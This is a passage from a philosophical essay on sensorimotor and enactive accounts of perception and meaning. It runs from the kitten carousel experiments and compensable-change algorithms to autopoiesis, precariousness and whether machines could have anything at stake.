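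Gibson held that animals obtain such information by moving about, but it makes no difference which movement reveals it. An observer can walk round the plank, turn it in her hands or sit still while someone else turns it. Mossio and Taraborelli therefore call the role of movement in Gibson's theory instrumental. Hardly anyone disputes that perception depends on action in this sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action-based Theories of Perception* gives the example that sniffing around a room helps find the source of a smell.

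Movement has a larger role in a sensorimotor invariant because it is half of the relation that stays the same. Someone who received only the image sliding across the retina as the head turns would be missing that half. In a later paper, *On the relation between the enactive and the sensorimotor approach to perception*, Mossio and Taraborelli trace the disagreement to Gibson's realism, the view that perceptual information already exists in the surroundings and the animal picks it up.

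A program could find invariants such as cross ratios by watching films, without ever moving. De Loor and colleagues therefore need sensorimotor invariants if their machine is to have any reason to act. The sensorimotor theory they relied on was less developed than Gibson's. Mossio and Taraborelli observed in 2008 that Gibson's approach had four decades of experiments behind it, while nobody had yet turned the sensorimotor approach into a full experimental programme.

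### The kittens in the carousel

The experiment that sensorimotor theorists cite most often, by Richard Held and Alan Hein (1963), predates their theory. It tested whether animals learn to use their eyes by seeing alone or only by seeing the results of their own movements. Held and Hein raised ten pairs of kittens in the dark and put each pair in a lighted carousel for three hours a day. One kitten walked while a mechanism carried the other through matching movements, so that both received nearly the same visual stimulation.

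Held and Hein then tested the kittens on a visual cliff, an apparatus with a shallow drop on one side and an apparently deep one on the other. The kittens that had walked avoided the deep side. They also reached out with their paws when lowered towards a surface and blinked at approaching objects. The kittens that had been passengers failed these tests.

Being carried might have made the passengers timid or unresponsive in general. Hein and colleagues tested this possibility in 1970 by letting a single kitten see through one eye while it walked and through the other while the apparatus carried it. The kitten later passed the cliff test with the eye it had used while walking but failed with the other, whereas a generally timid or unresponsive kitten would have failed with both.

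Attention is harder to rule out, since a kitten may look around less when something carries it. In 1988 Walk and colleagues held the attention of passive kittens with toy cars racing round a track. Other kittens rode in a go-cart that they could start by lifting their heads. Both groups learned to tell the deep side from the shallow one without having walked through what they saw. Held also found that people wearing prisms that shifted their view adapted only when they moved their own arms or legs, but several later studies from other laboratories found adaptation after passive movement or no movement at all.

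The kitten experiment is therefore good evidence that walking helps, but weak evidence that it is indispensable. It also doesn't show whether the passengers needed to make the movements themselves or only needed motor signals that matched what they saw. The difference matters for machines, because the network trained on the implants would have a complete record of such signals without having moved. Researchers can separate these two possibilities in a simulation, but not easily in a kitten.

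### Changes that an agent can cancel

In the 1890s, the mathematician Henri Poincaré asked how anyone could get the idea of space from sensations that are not themselves spatial. He answered that people find out which changes they can undo. *Space as an Invention of Active Agents* (Terekhov and O'Regan, 2016) explains this with a red ball. If the ball moves a metre away, its image on the retina changes, but a person can restore the old image by walking a metre after it. If the ball turns blue, walking will not restore the red. A compensable change is a sensory change, caused by the surroundings, that the agent can cancel by moving. Poincaré thought these were the changes we call movements in space.

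Philipona, O'Regan and colleagues (2003), in *Perception of the structure of the physical world*, turned his idea into a procedure for an algorithm attached to an unknown body in an unknown world. The algorithm sends out motor commands *M* and receives sensory inputs *S*. The inputs also depend on the state of the surroundings, *E*, to which it has no direct access:

*S* = φ(*M*, *E*)

The function φ combines everything between command and sensation, including the mechanics of the body, the physics of the world and the workings of the sensors. One can question the assumption that commands alone fix the body's position. Mossio and Taraborelli note that gravity, for example, also affects it.

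*S* depends on how the sensors encode things, which is arbitrary. The Roomba's engineers could have swapped the 0 and the 1 that stand for floor and cliff. So Philipona and colleagues looked for something that such a swap wouldn't change, and found it in the transformations that leave *S* unchanged.

Let *f* be a transformation that replaces one pair (*M*, *E*) with another and leaves the sensation as it was, so that φ(*f*(*M*, *E*)) = φ(*M*, *E*) for every pair. Now replace the sensors with others that deliver the same information in a different code, so that the new input is *h*(*S*), where *h* is some reversible function. Applying *h* to both sides gives

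*h*(φ(*f*(*M*, *E*))) = *h*(φ(*M*, *E*))

The transformation also leaves the new input unchanged. Because *h* is reversible, the converse also holds, so the old and new sensors have exactly the same invisible transformations.

This set also captures everything about φ that does not depend on the code. Swapping two pairs (*M*, *E*), while leaving every other pair alone, is an invisible transformation if and only if both pairs produce the same sensation. The full set of invisible transformations therefore determines which situations feel the same to the agent, leaving open only the label that each sensation carries.

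Philipona and colleagues illustrate this with a light sensor of unknown make near a single lamp. Whatever its units, its readings are the same at every point on a sphere centred on the lamp, so moving the sensor around the lamp at a fixed distance is an invisible transformation.

An algorithm cannot list these transformations directly, because they involve *E*. Philipona and colleagues focused on those that combine a change to the body with a separate change to the surroundings. For example, if the head and all the lights move a centimetre to the left together, the eyes receive the same input as before. These combined changes are Poincaré's compensations, and the algorithm can detect them from sensory input.

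For small changes, the relation is approximately linear:

Δ*S* ≈ *A*Δ*M* + *B*Δ*E*

The matrix *A* gives the effect of each small movement on the sensations, and *B* gives the effect of each small change in the surroundings. Three counts are then enough:

- *p* is the number of independent sensory changes that the agent can produce by moving while the surroundings stay still.
- *e* is the number that the surroundings can produce while the agent keeps its motor command fixed.
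- *b* is the number that the two can produce together.

"Independent" means that no combination of the others yields the same change. If the body and the surroundings affected the senses in entirely different ways, *b* would equal *p* + *e*. Any sensory change that either of them can produce gets counted twice in *p* + *e* but only once in *b*. The number of compensable dimensions is the difference:

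*d* = *p* + *e* − *b*

If both the agent and its surroundings can produce a change, the agent can cancel it by making the opposite movement. The count can go wrong if the senses are too poor. With a single light cell, *p*, *e* and *b* would all be 1, and the agent would seem able to cancel every change in the surroundings, because a single number can only go up or down. Philipona and colleagues therefore assume that the senses are rich enough to register every change in the surroundings while the body is still.

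### The simulated rat

They tested the procedure on the simulated head of a rat, surrounded by nine small lights. Each eye had 40 light-sensitive cells, each ear had one loudness sensor, and each side of the jaw had four whiskers. The researchers mixed these 90 signals at random into 300 sensory inputs. They scrambled the motor side in the same way, so that 300 motor outputs controlled 16 properties of the head. Six were the head's position and orientation. Each eye had five more, three for the direction of gaze and two for the openings of the pupil and the eyelids.

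The algorithm began by issuing random commands while the lights stayed still. It found 14 independent sensory changes rather than 16, because opening the pupil and opening the eyelids both just let more light into the eye. It then held its command fixed while the lights moved, and found 27 independent changes, three directions of movement for each of nine lights. Putting the two collections together left only 35. The number of compensable dimensions was therefore

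*d* = 14 + 27 − 35 = 6

A rigid object in three-dimensional space can move in six independent ways, three translations and three rotations. The algorithm also computed commands to produce the six compensable changes. These commands moved the head as a rigid whole, whereas random commands had turned the head, swivelled the eyes and opened the lids without any coordination. The eight changes that the rat could produce but the lights could not were the three movements of each eyeball and changes in the amount of light entering each eye.

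Finding six dimensions from 600 unlabelled numbers is a striking result, but it falls short of discovering three-dimensional space, because other structures also have six dimensions. A point moving freely in a six-dimensional space, for example, has six independent translations and no rotations. To tell the cases apart, the algorithm would have to combine movements and check whether their order matters. Two translations lead to the same place in either order, while two rotations about different axes generally do not. Philipona and colleagues set out the mathematics for this test, but in the reported simulation each of the six commands was still an arbitrary mixture of translation and rotation. Laflaquière, O'Regan and colleagues argue more generally that knowing the number of dimensions is not enough to have the notion of space.

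### When the extra dimension is not space

A smaller example shows that compensable changes need not be movements at all. An agent at position *x* on a line has an eye whose pupil opens to an area *a*. There is one light on the same line, at position *y* and with brightness *L*. What the eye registers depends on where the light is relative to the agent and on how much light gets in:

*S* = (*y* − *x*, *aL*)

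Suppose that the agent is at 2 with its pupil at 1, and the light is at 5 with a brightness of 8. The sensation is (3, 8). If the light moves to 6, the sensation becomes (4, 8), and the agent can restore it by stepping to 3. The agent can produce two independent changes, by stepping and by adjusting its pupil, so *p* = 2. The light can only move, so *e* = 1. Together they still produce only two kinds of change, so *b* = 2 and

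*d* = 2 + 1 − 2 = 1

This is the right answer for an agent that lives on a line. Now let the brightness vary too. If it falls from 8 to 4, the sensation changes from (3, 8) to (3, 4), and the agent can restore it by opening its pupil to 2. The surroundings now produce two independent changes, while *p* and *b* stay the same:

*d* = 2 + 2 − 2 = 2

The agent still has only one direction to move in. More light-sensitive cells would not correct the count, because every cell's signal would depend on the same two quantities. Checking whether order matters would not help either, because stepping and then opening the pupil has the same result as the reverse order.

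The rat avoided this only because its lights never changed in brightness. Its pupils were adjustable, so if all nine lights had brightened and dimmed together, the count would probably have been 14 + 28 − 35 = 7.

Laflaquière, O'Regan and colleagues (2018) accept this consequence in *Discovering space*. They write that an agent able to adjust the sensitivity of its sensors would treat the overall intensity of light as one more "spatial" dimension, and that this would suit it perfectly well, since it could cancel changes of intensity just as it cancels displacements. Conversely, an agent confined to a plane would mistake an object's movement out of the plane for a change in the object itself.

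Terekhov and O'Regan described an agent that has a sort of space but cannot move through real space. It consists of a single hair cell, like those in the inner ear, in a world of continuous musical notes. The cell responds most strongly when a note matches its natural frequency, which the agent can alter by stiffening or relaxing the cell. When any chord shifts up by some interval, the agent can recover its earlier sensations by retuning the cell by the same interval. For this agent, transposing a chord has the same structure as moving an object has for us, and the musical scale takes the place of space. Terekhov and O'Regan call this a "false notion of space".

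"False" seems too harsh, because pitches do have the structure that the agent finds in them, and its expectations about chords would be correct. It would be mistaken if it said that the chord had moved across the room, but it has no way of saying that. Terekhov and O'Regan also suggest that there may be no physical space outside us, which the example doesn't support. The fact that a musical world could produce a space-like structure gives us no particular reason to think we live in such a world. The example does establish something close to Newman's point about patterns. A structure of compensable changes fits more than one kind of world, so someone who looked only at the structure could not tell which kind it came from.

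### From compensation to prediction

An agent must do much more than count dimensions to find its way around. In their main simulation, Terekhov and O'Regan gave an agent a small movable retina with nine light sensors, and eight internal sensors that registered the retina's position in the agent's body. The agent scanned a scene of 200 lights, jumped to a new place and scanned again. For each retina position before the jump, it then found the position after the jump that gave the same nine light readings.

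The matches for a given jump were the same whatever the scene contained. The agent could recognise that a circle of lights and then a star had undergone the same displacement, although the two produced quite different sensations. It could also tell a jump from a distortion of the scene, because in pilot runs a distortion yielded less than 3 per cent as many matches as a rigid shift. By chaining the matches for several short jumps, it could work out that two different routes led to the same place. Its retina could slide but not turn, so it treated position, but not orientation, as spatial.

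*Discovering space* added distance. The agent was a simulated arm with three segments, four joints and a simple eye at its tip, which faced an object made of ten lights. The object moved through roughly 4,000 positions, most of them out of the arm's reach, and the arm found a compensating posture for 648. Laflaquière and colleagues mapped these postures by how similar their joint angles were. The map put the right neighbours together, but it was rolled up like a tube, because equal distances in the room require unequal changes in the joints. One displacement of the object can be cancelled from many starting postures, and all those cancelling movements should count as equally long. After ten rounds of corrections on this principle, the map was flat, and a straight path on it took the eye along a straight path in the room.

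The simulation illustrates the theory better than it tests it. To save computing time, the researchers calculated the postures that would restore the arm's sensations instead of making the arm search for them. The calculation used a model of the arm and the known displacement of the object, neither of which a naive agent would have. The researchers acknowledge this and call the method unrealistic as an account of development.

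In *Unsupervised Emergence of Spatial Structure from Sensorimotor Prediction*, Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz (2018) did without this help. They trained a neural network to predict what an agent would sense after a movement. One part of the network turned each motor command into a code of three numbers. The other part predicted the next sensation from the current one and the codes for the commands before and after the movement. Training rewarded only accurate prediction. They tried this with a small grid world and with a jointed arm in a room, with ten distance sensors at the arm's tip, and they varied when the surroundings moved.

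| When the surroundings moved | Prediction | What the three-number code captured |
|---|---|---|
| During each of the agent's movements | Poor | No spatial structure |
| Never | Good | Which positions are neighbours, but not their distances |
| Only between the agent's movements | Good | Neighbours and relative distances, almost exactly |

An example for the last row is an arm that moves a camera from the top of a bottle to the bottom, which produces a certain sensory change. If the bottle is elsewhere, the arm needs different joint movements to produce the same change. A network that codes all these joint movements as the same shift can apply what it has learned in one place to every other. The network can learn this coding only if the bottle sometimes moves between camera movements, and it can't learn anything if the bottle moves during them.

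Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz acknowledge that the explanation is incomplete. In theory, the second part of the network could have made good predictions from almost any code, and they do not know exactly why training produced a spatial one. But the result held when they replaced the distance sensors with a 16-pixel colour camera and let the code use 25 numbers instead of three.

They concluded that action is essential for discovering space and that their results cast doubt on purely passive approaches. This is right about a learner that receives only sensations, but the network itself did not need to act. The researchers had the simulated agent move at random, collected three million examples of the command and sensation before and after a movement, and trained the network on them. If another robot of the same build had gathered the examples, the network would have learned the same thing.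 So a network trained on the recordings from the implants need not be at a disadvantage for never having moved, at least in learning spatial structure. It would have a motor signal to go with each change in what it saw, which the kittens in the carousel lacked.

An agent that moves itself still has advantages. It can choose the movement that would settle an uncertainty, and it can move at random, which makes it easier to tell causes from coincidences. In ordinary life, people often turn their heads because they have heard something, so a network trained on recordings of them might treat the turn as the cause of the sound. When the commands are random, as in the simulation, nothing in the surroundings can have prompted them. But both abilities only help the agent gather evidence, which someone else's well-chosen experiments could also supply.

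Later work covers a wider range of agents. A fixed arm always gets the same sensation from the same posture in the same room, but a walking robot can hold the same posture in two different places. Godon, Argentieri and Gas (2020), in *A Formal Account of Structuring Motor Actions With Sensory Prediction*, therefore describe actions as changes from one situation to another. They prove that, under certain conditions, predictions combine in the same way as the actions themselves. For example, if an agent's prediction for one action always undoes its prediction for another, the agent can infer that the actions are opposites without knowing where they take it.

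*Grounding object perception in a naive agent's sensorimotor experience* (2016) treats objects similarly, describing an object, from the agent's side, as a group of sensations and movements whose connections stay fixed while the rest of the agent's experience changes. According to *Grounding Perception* (2018), a sensory input has significance for a naive agent only through the changes the agent can make from there. The robot models that Coelho Mollo and Millière described in 2026 learn from much richer data of the same general kind. But they are trained to complete tasks, and good task performance alone does not show whether a model has separated the changes it can cancel from those it cannot.

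### Who has the use of it

De Loor and colleagues start from the premise that an artificial system can set up its own sensorimotor invariants. This holds for spatial structure, if "own" means that the system learned the invariants from the effects of movement. The prediction network is better evidence for it than the simulated ants they cited, because the network learned without being given its sensors' positions or rewards for reaching any location. The mathematics also explains why the result doesn't depend on the designers' choice of code.

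The network uses the structure only to predict, and it predicts because the researchers wrote a training objective that penalises errors. Several of these papers assume that a naive agent has a drive to simplify or control its experience. In an animal, such a drive would need an explanation, but in the simulations it is part of the program. To test the arm's map, Laflaquière and colleagues picked random starting points and computed the shortest routes to random targets, which the arm had no reason to reach.

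It is also the researchers who identify the structure as space. To show that the three-number code matched the sensor's positions, Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz had to fit one to the other, which they could do because they knew the true positions. The network never made that comparison. In *Is there something out there?*, the 2003 article in which they first counted the dimensions, Philipona, O'Regan and Jean-Pierre Nadal say that a simulated organism can deduce the dimension of "what the organism will call physical space", though the organism does not call it anything.

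A defender could reply that babies don't call it anything either, which is a fair answer to the point about names. But a baby who has begun to understand how her arm moves through space uses that understanding to get things she wants, and she is frustrated when she can't reach them. The simulated agents have learned equally well which movements cancel which changes, but it makes no difference to them whether they can cancel any.

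The emphasis on cancelling also leaves out actions that an agent cannot undo. Godon and colleagues assume that an agent can reverse each of its actions, but they mention an exception, an agent that jumps down from a height it cannot jump back up. They reply that the agent may find another way up, but a Roomba that has driven over the top stair will not find one.

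## Sense-making: when things matter to the system itself

The simulated arm that learned which movements cancel which changes had no use for what it learned. Autopoietic enactivists see this as a reason to reject the first premise of De Loor and colleagues, that meaning rests on sensorimotor invariants. They argue that a regularity means nothing to a system unless something can go well or badly for that system. De Jaegher (2013), in *Embodiment and sense-making in autism*, argues that embodied creatures care about their world because a living body has needs.

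Their standard example is a bacterium that swims towards sugar. *Escherichia coli* swims in a fairly straight line for about a second, then tumbles on the spot and sets off in a random new direction. As it swims, it compares the current sugar concentration with that of a few seconds ago. If the concentration is rising, it tumbles less often, so it travels further up the gradient than down it and gradually nears the source.

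An engineer could build a small wheeled robot that finds a lamp by the same method a bacterium uses to find sugar. Their sensorimotor loops would match, and so would any invariants in them. Autopoietic enactivists hold that only the bacterium makes sense of its surroundings, because sugar keeps it alive, while reaching the lamp does nothing to sustain the robot.

### A network that keeps itself going

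The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined the word autopoiesis in the early 1970s for the way a living cell continually produces itself. Di Paolo and Thompson (2012), in *The Enactive Approach*, describe part of the process. The cell's membrane keeps the catalysts that its metabolism depends on from drifting apart. But the membrane keeps breaking down, and the cell can repair it only with components that the metabolism makes.

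Autonomy is the more general property of a network of processes that depend on and regenerate one another, and so maintain a distinct unit. Di Paolo and Thompson explain how an investigator could find such a network by interfering with one process at a time and watching what happens to the others. One process is an *enabling condition* of another if the second would stop without the first. Turning the dial on a thermostat only changes the temperature at which the room settles, but unplugging the equipment stops the regulation altogether, so the power supply is an enabling condition of the regulation and the dial is not. A set of processes has operational closure if every member enables another member and is enabled by another member. Such a network can still depend on things outside it, as plants depend on the sun.

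Closure alone is too easy to achieve. The cells of a cellular automaton, a computer grid in which each cell's state depends on its neighbours, can keep one another stable indefinitely. Di Paolo and Thompson therefore also require precariousness, meaning that each process would run down without the network's support, whatever outside help it had. A living cell meets this condition because its parts are always decaying and it needs a steady supply of energy and matter to replace them.

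Viability is the range of conditions within which a system can continue to exist as the system it is. Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, argued that self-production is not enough to establish norms by which whatever keeps a cell going is good for it and whatever threatens it is bad. A system either produces itself or doesn't, and as long as it does, nothing in the definition of autopoiesis makes one state better for it than another. The system might survive a good deal of damage without registering that anything had got worse.

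Suppose that a cell dies when its energy store falls to 10 units. One cell has 40 units and is losing 2 a minute, so at that rate it will die in 15 minutes. Another has only 25 but is gaining 1 a minute. Both are alive and producing themselves, so the concept of autopoiesis doesn't distinguish between them. Di Paolo thought the first cell could be doing badly by a standard of its own only if it could register the decline and act on it, a capacity he called adaptivity. When an adaptive system is close enough to the limits of its viability, it distinguishes tendencies that take it towards the limit from tendencies that take it away, and turns the first kind into the second. The first cell would do this if its falling energy store made it search for sugar and the sugar reversed the fall. Di Paolo and Thompson define sense-making as behaviour in relation to norms that a system brings about by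 being both autonomous and adaptive.

This definition requires the bacterium's swimming to depend on how well it is doing. Biologists long studied chemotaxis, the movement of cells along chemical gradients, as if it did not depend on the cell's condition. Julius Adler's 1969 finding that *E. coli* swims towards certain chemicals it cannot feed on gave them some reason to. But Di Paolo and Thompson cite evidence that metabolism matters in other species. Some bacteria ignore a chemical they cannot metabolise, even though it excites their sensors just as a food does. If researchers block the metabolism of one food, the bacteria stop swimming towards it but still pursue others. If a different food is already present, they may not pursue any of the attractants tested. In 2010 Matthew Egbert and colleagues reproduced several of these patterns in a simulation in which a self-sustaining cycle of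 chemical reactions influenced the bacterium's swimming.

The evidence supports the enactive account for these species, but it makes *E. coli* an awkward example. To the extent that *E. coli* follows the same rule whether it is hungry or full, its swimming is not adaptive in Di Paolo's sense. Natural selection set the rule, much as engineers set the Roomba's response to cliffs.

### The argument from stakes

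These ideas yield an argument against meaning in present machines:

1. Something has meaning for a system only if there is a norm by which things can go well or badly.
2. The norm is the system's own only if the system has something to lose.
3. Only a precarious system that maintains itself has something to lose.
4. Present digital machines are not such systems.
5. Therefore nothing has meaning for present digital machines themselves.

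In *Life is Precious Because it is Precarious*, Froese (2017) defends a strong version of the central idea, in which mortality is constitutive of meaning. On his view, a being's relation to its own death is part of what makes things matter to it. He accepts that this will disappoint anyone who wants a functionalist or logical solution to the problem of meaning, but he doesn't expect anyone to find one.

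If the argument is sound, De Loor and colleagues would have to give their imagined machine something to lose before it could make sense of anything, because finding invariants alone would not be enough.

### What a norm provides

The first premise is the easiest to accept. Suppose sunlight warms the metal strip in a thermostat, so the heating stays off although the rest of the room is cold. The owner would say the thermostat had got the room's temperature wrong, but the strip has bent exactly as a strip at that temperature does. There would be no mistake without a norm, and here the norm clearly comes from the owner, which is why few people think the cold matters to the thermostat.

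The radical enactivists Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin object to others' attempts to derive content from such norms. They accept that a bacterium's activity is directed at sugar, but deny that it has content that could be true or false. A bacterium that swims towards a useless chemical wastes energy, but it doesn't follow that it holds a false belief. Nothing in its behaviour determines whether the belief would be "this is sugar", "this is food" or "there is more over there". Hutto and Myin call the difficulty of getting from natural processes to content the "hard problem of content".

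Autopoietic enactivists can accept much of this, since Di Paolo and Thompson also deny that basic cognition consists in representing states of affairs. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that enactivists sometimes use "sense-making" as another name for the autonomous activity of living things, and sometimes take it to include interpretation, care and concern. Nobody disputes that bacteria are autonomously active, but the claim that they interpret and care needs a separate argument. In *Living systems*, Villalobos and Ward find a tension in the enactive approach's treatment of living beings as intentional systems directed at their environment.

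Gonçalves proposes to dissolve the problem by treating content as a tool scientists use to model a system, not as a property inside the system. This is a reasonable account of talk about representations in brains. But engineers find it equally useful to say that the Roomba's cliff bit represents a cliff, so content of this kind could not show that the bacterium has anything the Roomba lacks.

The dispute limits what the argument from stakes can prove about understanding. Having something to lose may explain why sugar matters to a bacterium, but it doesn't explain how anyone comes to think that something is sugar. A machine with stakes would need further abilities for its understanding to be comparable to a human's.

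### Norms from ancestors

Teleosemantics instead derives norms from evolved function. By that standard, a frog's fly detector can be wrong even if the frog has nothing to lose at the time. If a norm of this kind counts as the frog's own, the second premise is false. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training can give functions to a language model's internal states, so training might then give a machine norms of its own too.

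Viruses suggest that a system can have parts with functions without anything mattering to the system itself. Outside a host cell, a virus has no metabolism and does nothing to maintain itself, and inside one it relies on the cell's machinery to make new viruses. Yet natural selection has given its surface proteins the function of attaching to the host, and a misshapen protein will fail at this. We can say that the protein doesn't work properly without supposing that the failure matters to the virus.

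A thought experiment supports the same conclusion. If chemists assembled a working bacterium from molecules, it would have no ancestors, so on a strict selection theory its parts would have no functions. But it would starve without sugar as other bacteria do, so it is hard to deny that sugar would be good for it too.

On the other hand, some animals look irrational if viability is the only norm. Pacific salmon swim up rivers to spawn and die soon afterwards. Natural selection easily explains this behaviour, but an account based only on staying alive has to treat it as a failure. Di Paolo and Thompson say that a cognitive system follows the norm of its own "continued existence and flourishing". Flourishing could include spawning, but only if enactivists can define it without relying on what natural selection favoured.

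The theory of evolved function seems to explain when a part is working properly, while the theory of precariousness seems to explain why a whole organism can be better or worse off. The argument from stakes is about the whole organism, so the existence of evolved functions doesn't refute it. But their existence does show that defenders of the argument cannot take every norm in biology as evidence for their view.

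Enactivists also argue that a norm imposed from outside can never become a machine's own. Di Paolo, Rohde and De Jaegher (2007), in *Horizons for the Enactive Mind*, compare a system whose designer has fully specified its identity to something running on a rail track. Such a system may learn and adapt, but only within limits that someone else set. They add that a component that assigns values to situations wouldn't solve the problem, because meaning belongs to the activity of the whole agent.

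One could object that natural selection laid down the bacterium's track, since no bacterium chose its receptors. Di Paolo and colleagues can answer that the bacterium still makes its receptors, and that its limits result partly from its own activity. This is a real difference from a Roomba, which cannot make a cliff sensor. But this difference concerns what maintains the track, and a machine that repaired itself would have the same advantage even if engineers had designed every part.

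### People who act against their own survival

Terence MacSwiney, the Lord Mayor of Cork, died in a London prison in October 1920 after refusing food for 74 days in protest at his imprisonment. Eating would have met his metabolic needs and kept him alive, but by the standard he cared about it would have been a defeat. A theory that derives every norm from the need to stay alive wrongly implies that eating would have been a success for him and that refusing food was a failure.

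An enactivist might reply that MacSwiney had to be alive to pursue his cause. He did, but that makes life an enabling condition of his norms, not their source. Di Paolo and Thompson themselves distinguish a network from the outside conditions it depends on. A plant's needs are its own, for example, even though it depends on sunlight to grow.

A better answer is that a person maintains more than a body. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Di Paolo and colleagues distinguish the regulation of the organism from cycles of sensorimotor activity and interaction with other people. Each might give rise to norms. MacSwiney was also a republican and a public figure, and he could have lost both identities by ending his hunger strike.

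Habits are a more everyday example. Segundo-Ortin (2020), in *Agency From a Radical Embodied Standpoint*, uses nail-biting and smoking to criticise a theory that explains intentions through selection for useful behaviour, since nail-biting is irrelevant to survival and smoking harms it. The same examples are also a problem for a theory based only on metabolism. A smoker who has run out of cigarettes feels that something is wrong even though her lungs are better off. Her habit also has some of the features enactivists look for in a cell, since each cigarette makes the next more likely and the habit tends to weaken if she stops. If such a pattern can maintain itself, it might set a standard by which a missing cigarette is bad.

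In *The Problem of Meaning*, Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022) take seriously an enactive proposal to build artificial agents with sensorimotor autonomy. Such agents would have stable, self-sustaining patterns of interaction that could ground values, norms and goals, even without a metabolism.

Enactivists can therefore read the third premise in two ways. If "self-maintaining" covers habits and social identities as well as cells, the premise fits human life much better, but it no longer implies that meaning requires metabolism. They can instead restrict the term to systems that produce their own bodies, which excludes almost any machine but leaves MacSwiney's refusal and the smoker's craving unexplained. The broader version is more plausible, because a theory of human meaning has to account for what people do with their lives as well as how they stay alive. However, it makes the fourth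 premise harder to defend.

### Whether a computer can be autonomous

Villalobos and Dewhurst (2017), in *Enactive autonomy in computational systems*, argue that even a very simple computer can meet the enactive criteria. Their example is a physical Turing machine, which reads symbols on a tape, changes them and moves along the tape according to fixed rules. They treat the tape as the machine's environment. What the machine reads determines what it does, which in turn affects what it reads next. This loop is closed because the machine reads and writes on the same tape. If it wrote on a separate tape, its writing would never affect what it read later. Enactivists describe the nervous system as closed in much the same way.

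Villalobos and Dewhurst also argue that the machine determines its own responses. A symbol on the tape triggers a change, but the machine's structure determines what that change is, so a machine with a different structure would respond differently to the same symbol. They take this idea from Maturana, who applied it to every physical system. In their example, a phone reacts to the touch of a finger and a marble table doesn't, because the two have different structures.

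These arguments succeed against enactivists who rely on circularity or self-determination, because a condition that a marble table satisfies cannot distinguish minds from machines. But the closed loop between head and tape is weaker than the operational closure that Di Paolo and Thompson define. The machine needs the tape to compute, but the tape would survive without the machine, so the enabling relation runs in only one direction.

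To make the dependence mutual, Villalobos and Dewhurst imagine a mobile Turing machine that runs on chemical energy and computes where to find more of it. Its computation and its energy supply would each stop without the other. They think this machine would have some degree of precariousness, "or something close to that". They admit they have not addressed norms, purposes or how the machine marks itself off from its surroundings.

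A robot that drives to its charger when the battery is low comes close to this example. If it fails to reach the charger, its computations stop, but its wheels, motors and stored program remain intact. Someone could charge it a month later and it would work as before. A bacterium without energy for that long would usually have begun to fall apart.

Some living things can also stop and start again, which makes the contrast less sharp. Clinics keep human embryos frozen for years, with almost no metabolic activity, and some later develop into healthy children. An enactivist can reply that an embryo isn't making sense of anything while it is frozen. But then the robot's ability to survive being switched off does not show that nothing matters to it while it is on. The more important difference is that an active cell has to remake its own parts, whereas the robot only has to recharge its battery.

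Language models lack even the robot's limited form of self-maintenance. A trained model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, stay the same on a disk whether or not anyone runs the model, and a copy can replace them if the disk fails. Unlike a smoker's habit, its learned tendencies therefore don't need exercise to survive. If precariousness is required for meaning, the fourth premise is true of an ordinary language model and largely true of the robot.

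Di Paolo and Thompson point out that a model of an autonomous system is no more autonomous than a model of a river is wet, and they doubt that any program could fully capture precariousness. A programmer can make a simulated cell decay by reducing a number at each step, but the computer carries out that step as reliably as any other. This is a good argument against finding stakes inside a simulation on a well-maintained computer. But it does not rule out stakes for a physical machine whose computations help keep it from breaking down, so it does not show that computation itself prevents a system from having stakes.

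Gonçalves argued in 2025 that autopoietic enactivism is a biologically grounded form of functionalism, the view that mental states are defined by the roles they play in a system. He holds that enactivism is also compatible with computation, if computation means the operations of a physical mechanism and not the manipulation of meaningful symbols. Di Paolo and Thompson reject functionalism because they regard precariousness as an absence, since the parts of a precarious system lack the permanence to carry on alone. But functional descriptions often include absences. For example, saying that a pump has to run because a boat leaks describes a role that would be the same whatever the pump was made of. Gonçalves is therefore right that enactivists have no general reason to exclude computational systems, though this doesn't make any existing computer precarious.

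In *Conscious Artificial Intelligence and Biological Naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth argued that consciousness may depend on our nature as living organisms. If he is right, a self-maintaining machine could have something at stake without feeling anything. This would not refute De Loor and colleagues, whose argument leaves out consciousness, but it would be another reason to doubt that the machine's sense-making was much like ours.

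### Whether meaning could change what a machine does

Some enactivists think stakes are still not enough. Froese and Taguchi accept the link between meaning and precariousness, but argue that the enactive approach has not explained how meaning could affect behaviour. If physical processes fully determine what an organism does, its chemistry already explains each movement, and the meaning of the sugar adds nothing to the explanation. They propose revising our concept of nature to allow for physical indeterminacy at the scale of living things.

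Froese, Karelin and Ikegami, in *Making meaning matter with irruption theory*, develop the proposal into a test. They use the example of Sid, who climbs a hill because he wants to. A complex process in his brain also causes him to climb, and they ask what the wanting adds if that process is sufficient by itself. Under their "participation criterion", behaviour with a purpose must differ measurably, at least in principle, from behaviour without one, and the difference cannot rest on physiological factors that already have a complete explanation of their own. They suggest that the underlying processes become less predictable when meaning affects an organism, but acknowledge that this is speculative.

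No fully deterministic system can meet the criterion set by Froese and colleagues. Engineers design digital computers to produce the same result from the same program and inputs, so an ordinary computer would fail even if its existence were precarious. Adding physical randomness would remove the determinism, but a Roomba that occasionally turned left because of a radioactive decay would still not care about falling down the stairs. Froese and colleagues do not claim that randomness is sufficient, but they still need to explain what would make an unpredictable movement an effect of meaning rather than noise.

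The bacteria that ignore useless chemicals suggest a simpler view. Two chemicals excite their sensors in the same way, but the bacteria pursue only the one they can metabolise. Whether something is food therefore makes a measurable difference to what they do, without any gap in the physical causes. The chemistry of metabolism explains this difference completely, as Froese and colleagues could reply, but that is a problem only if being food is something over and above the chemistry. If being good for a bacterium consists in helping to sustain it, the chemical explanation describes how this value affects behaviour, so it doesn't show that the value makes no difference. The same would hold for a deterministic machine if what it pursued really helped to sustain it.

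## Artificial systems built to maintain themselves

The psychologist Domenico Parisi described a robot with two extra inputs, which its designer calls hunger and thirst. If the robot drank whenever the thirst input was high, an observer might say that it wanted to stop being thirsty. Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, thought this would be a metaphor at best. The input is one more number that affects the robot's motors, and only the observer interprets it as thirst.

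Following the philosopher Hans Jonas, they traced the problem to a difference in how machines and organisms exist. A target-seeking torpedo is still a torpedo when it is in storage with its motor off, whereas an organism has to keep going to exist. They concluded that engineers should stop adding motives to finished machines and look instead for conditions in which a system would have to keep itself going and so come to have goals of its own.

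### Design principles for enactive AI

Froese and Ziemke proposed two principles for such systems. The system must be able to generate its own identity, and it must actively regulate its sensorimotor interaction in relation to a viability constraint.

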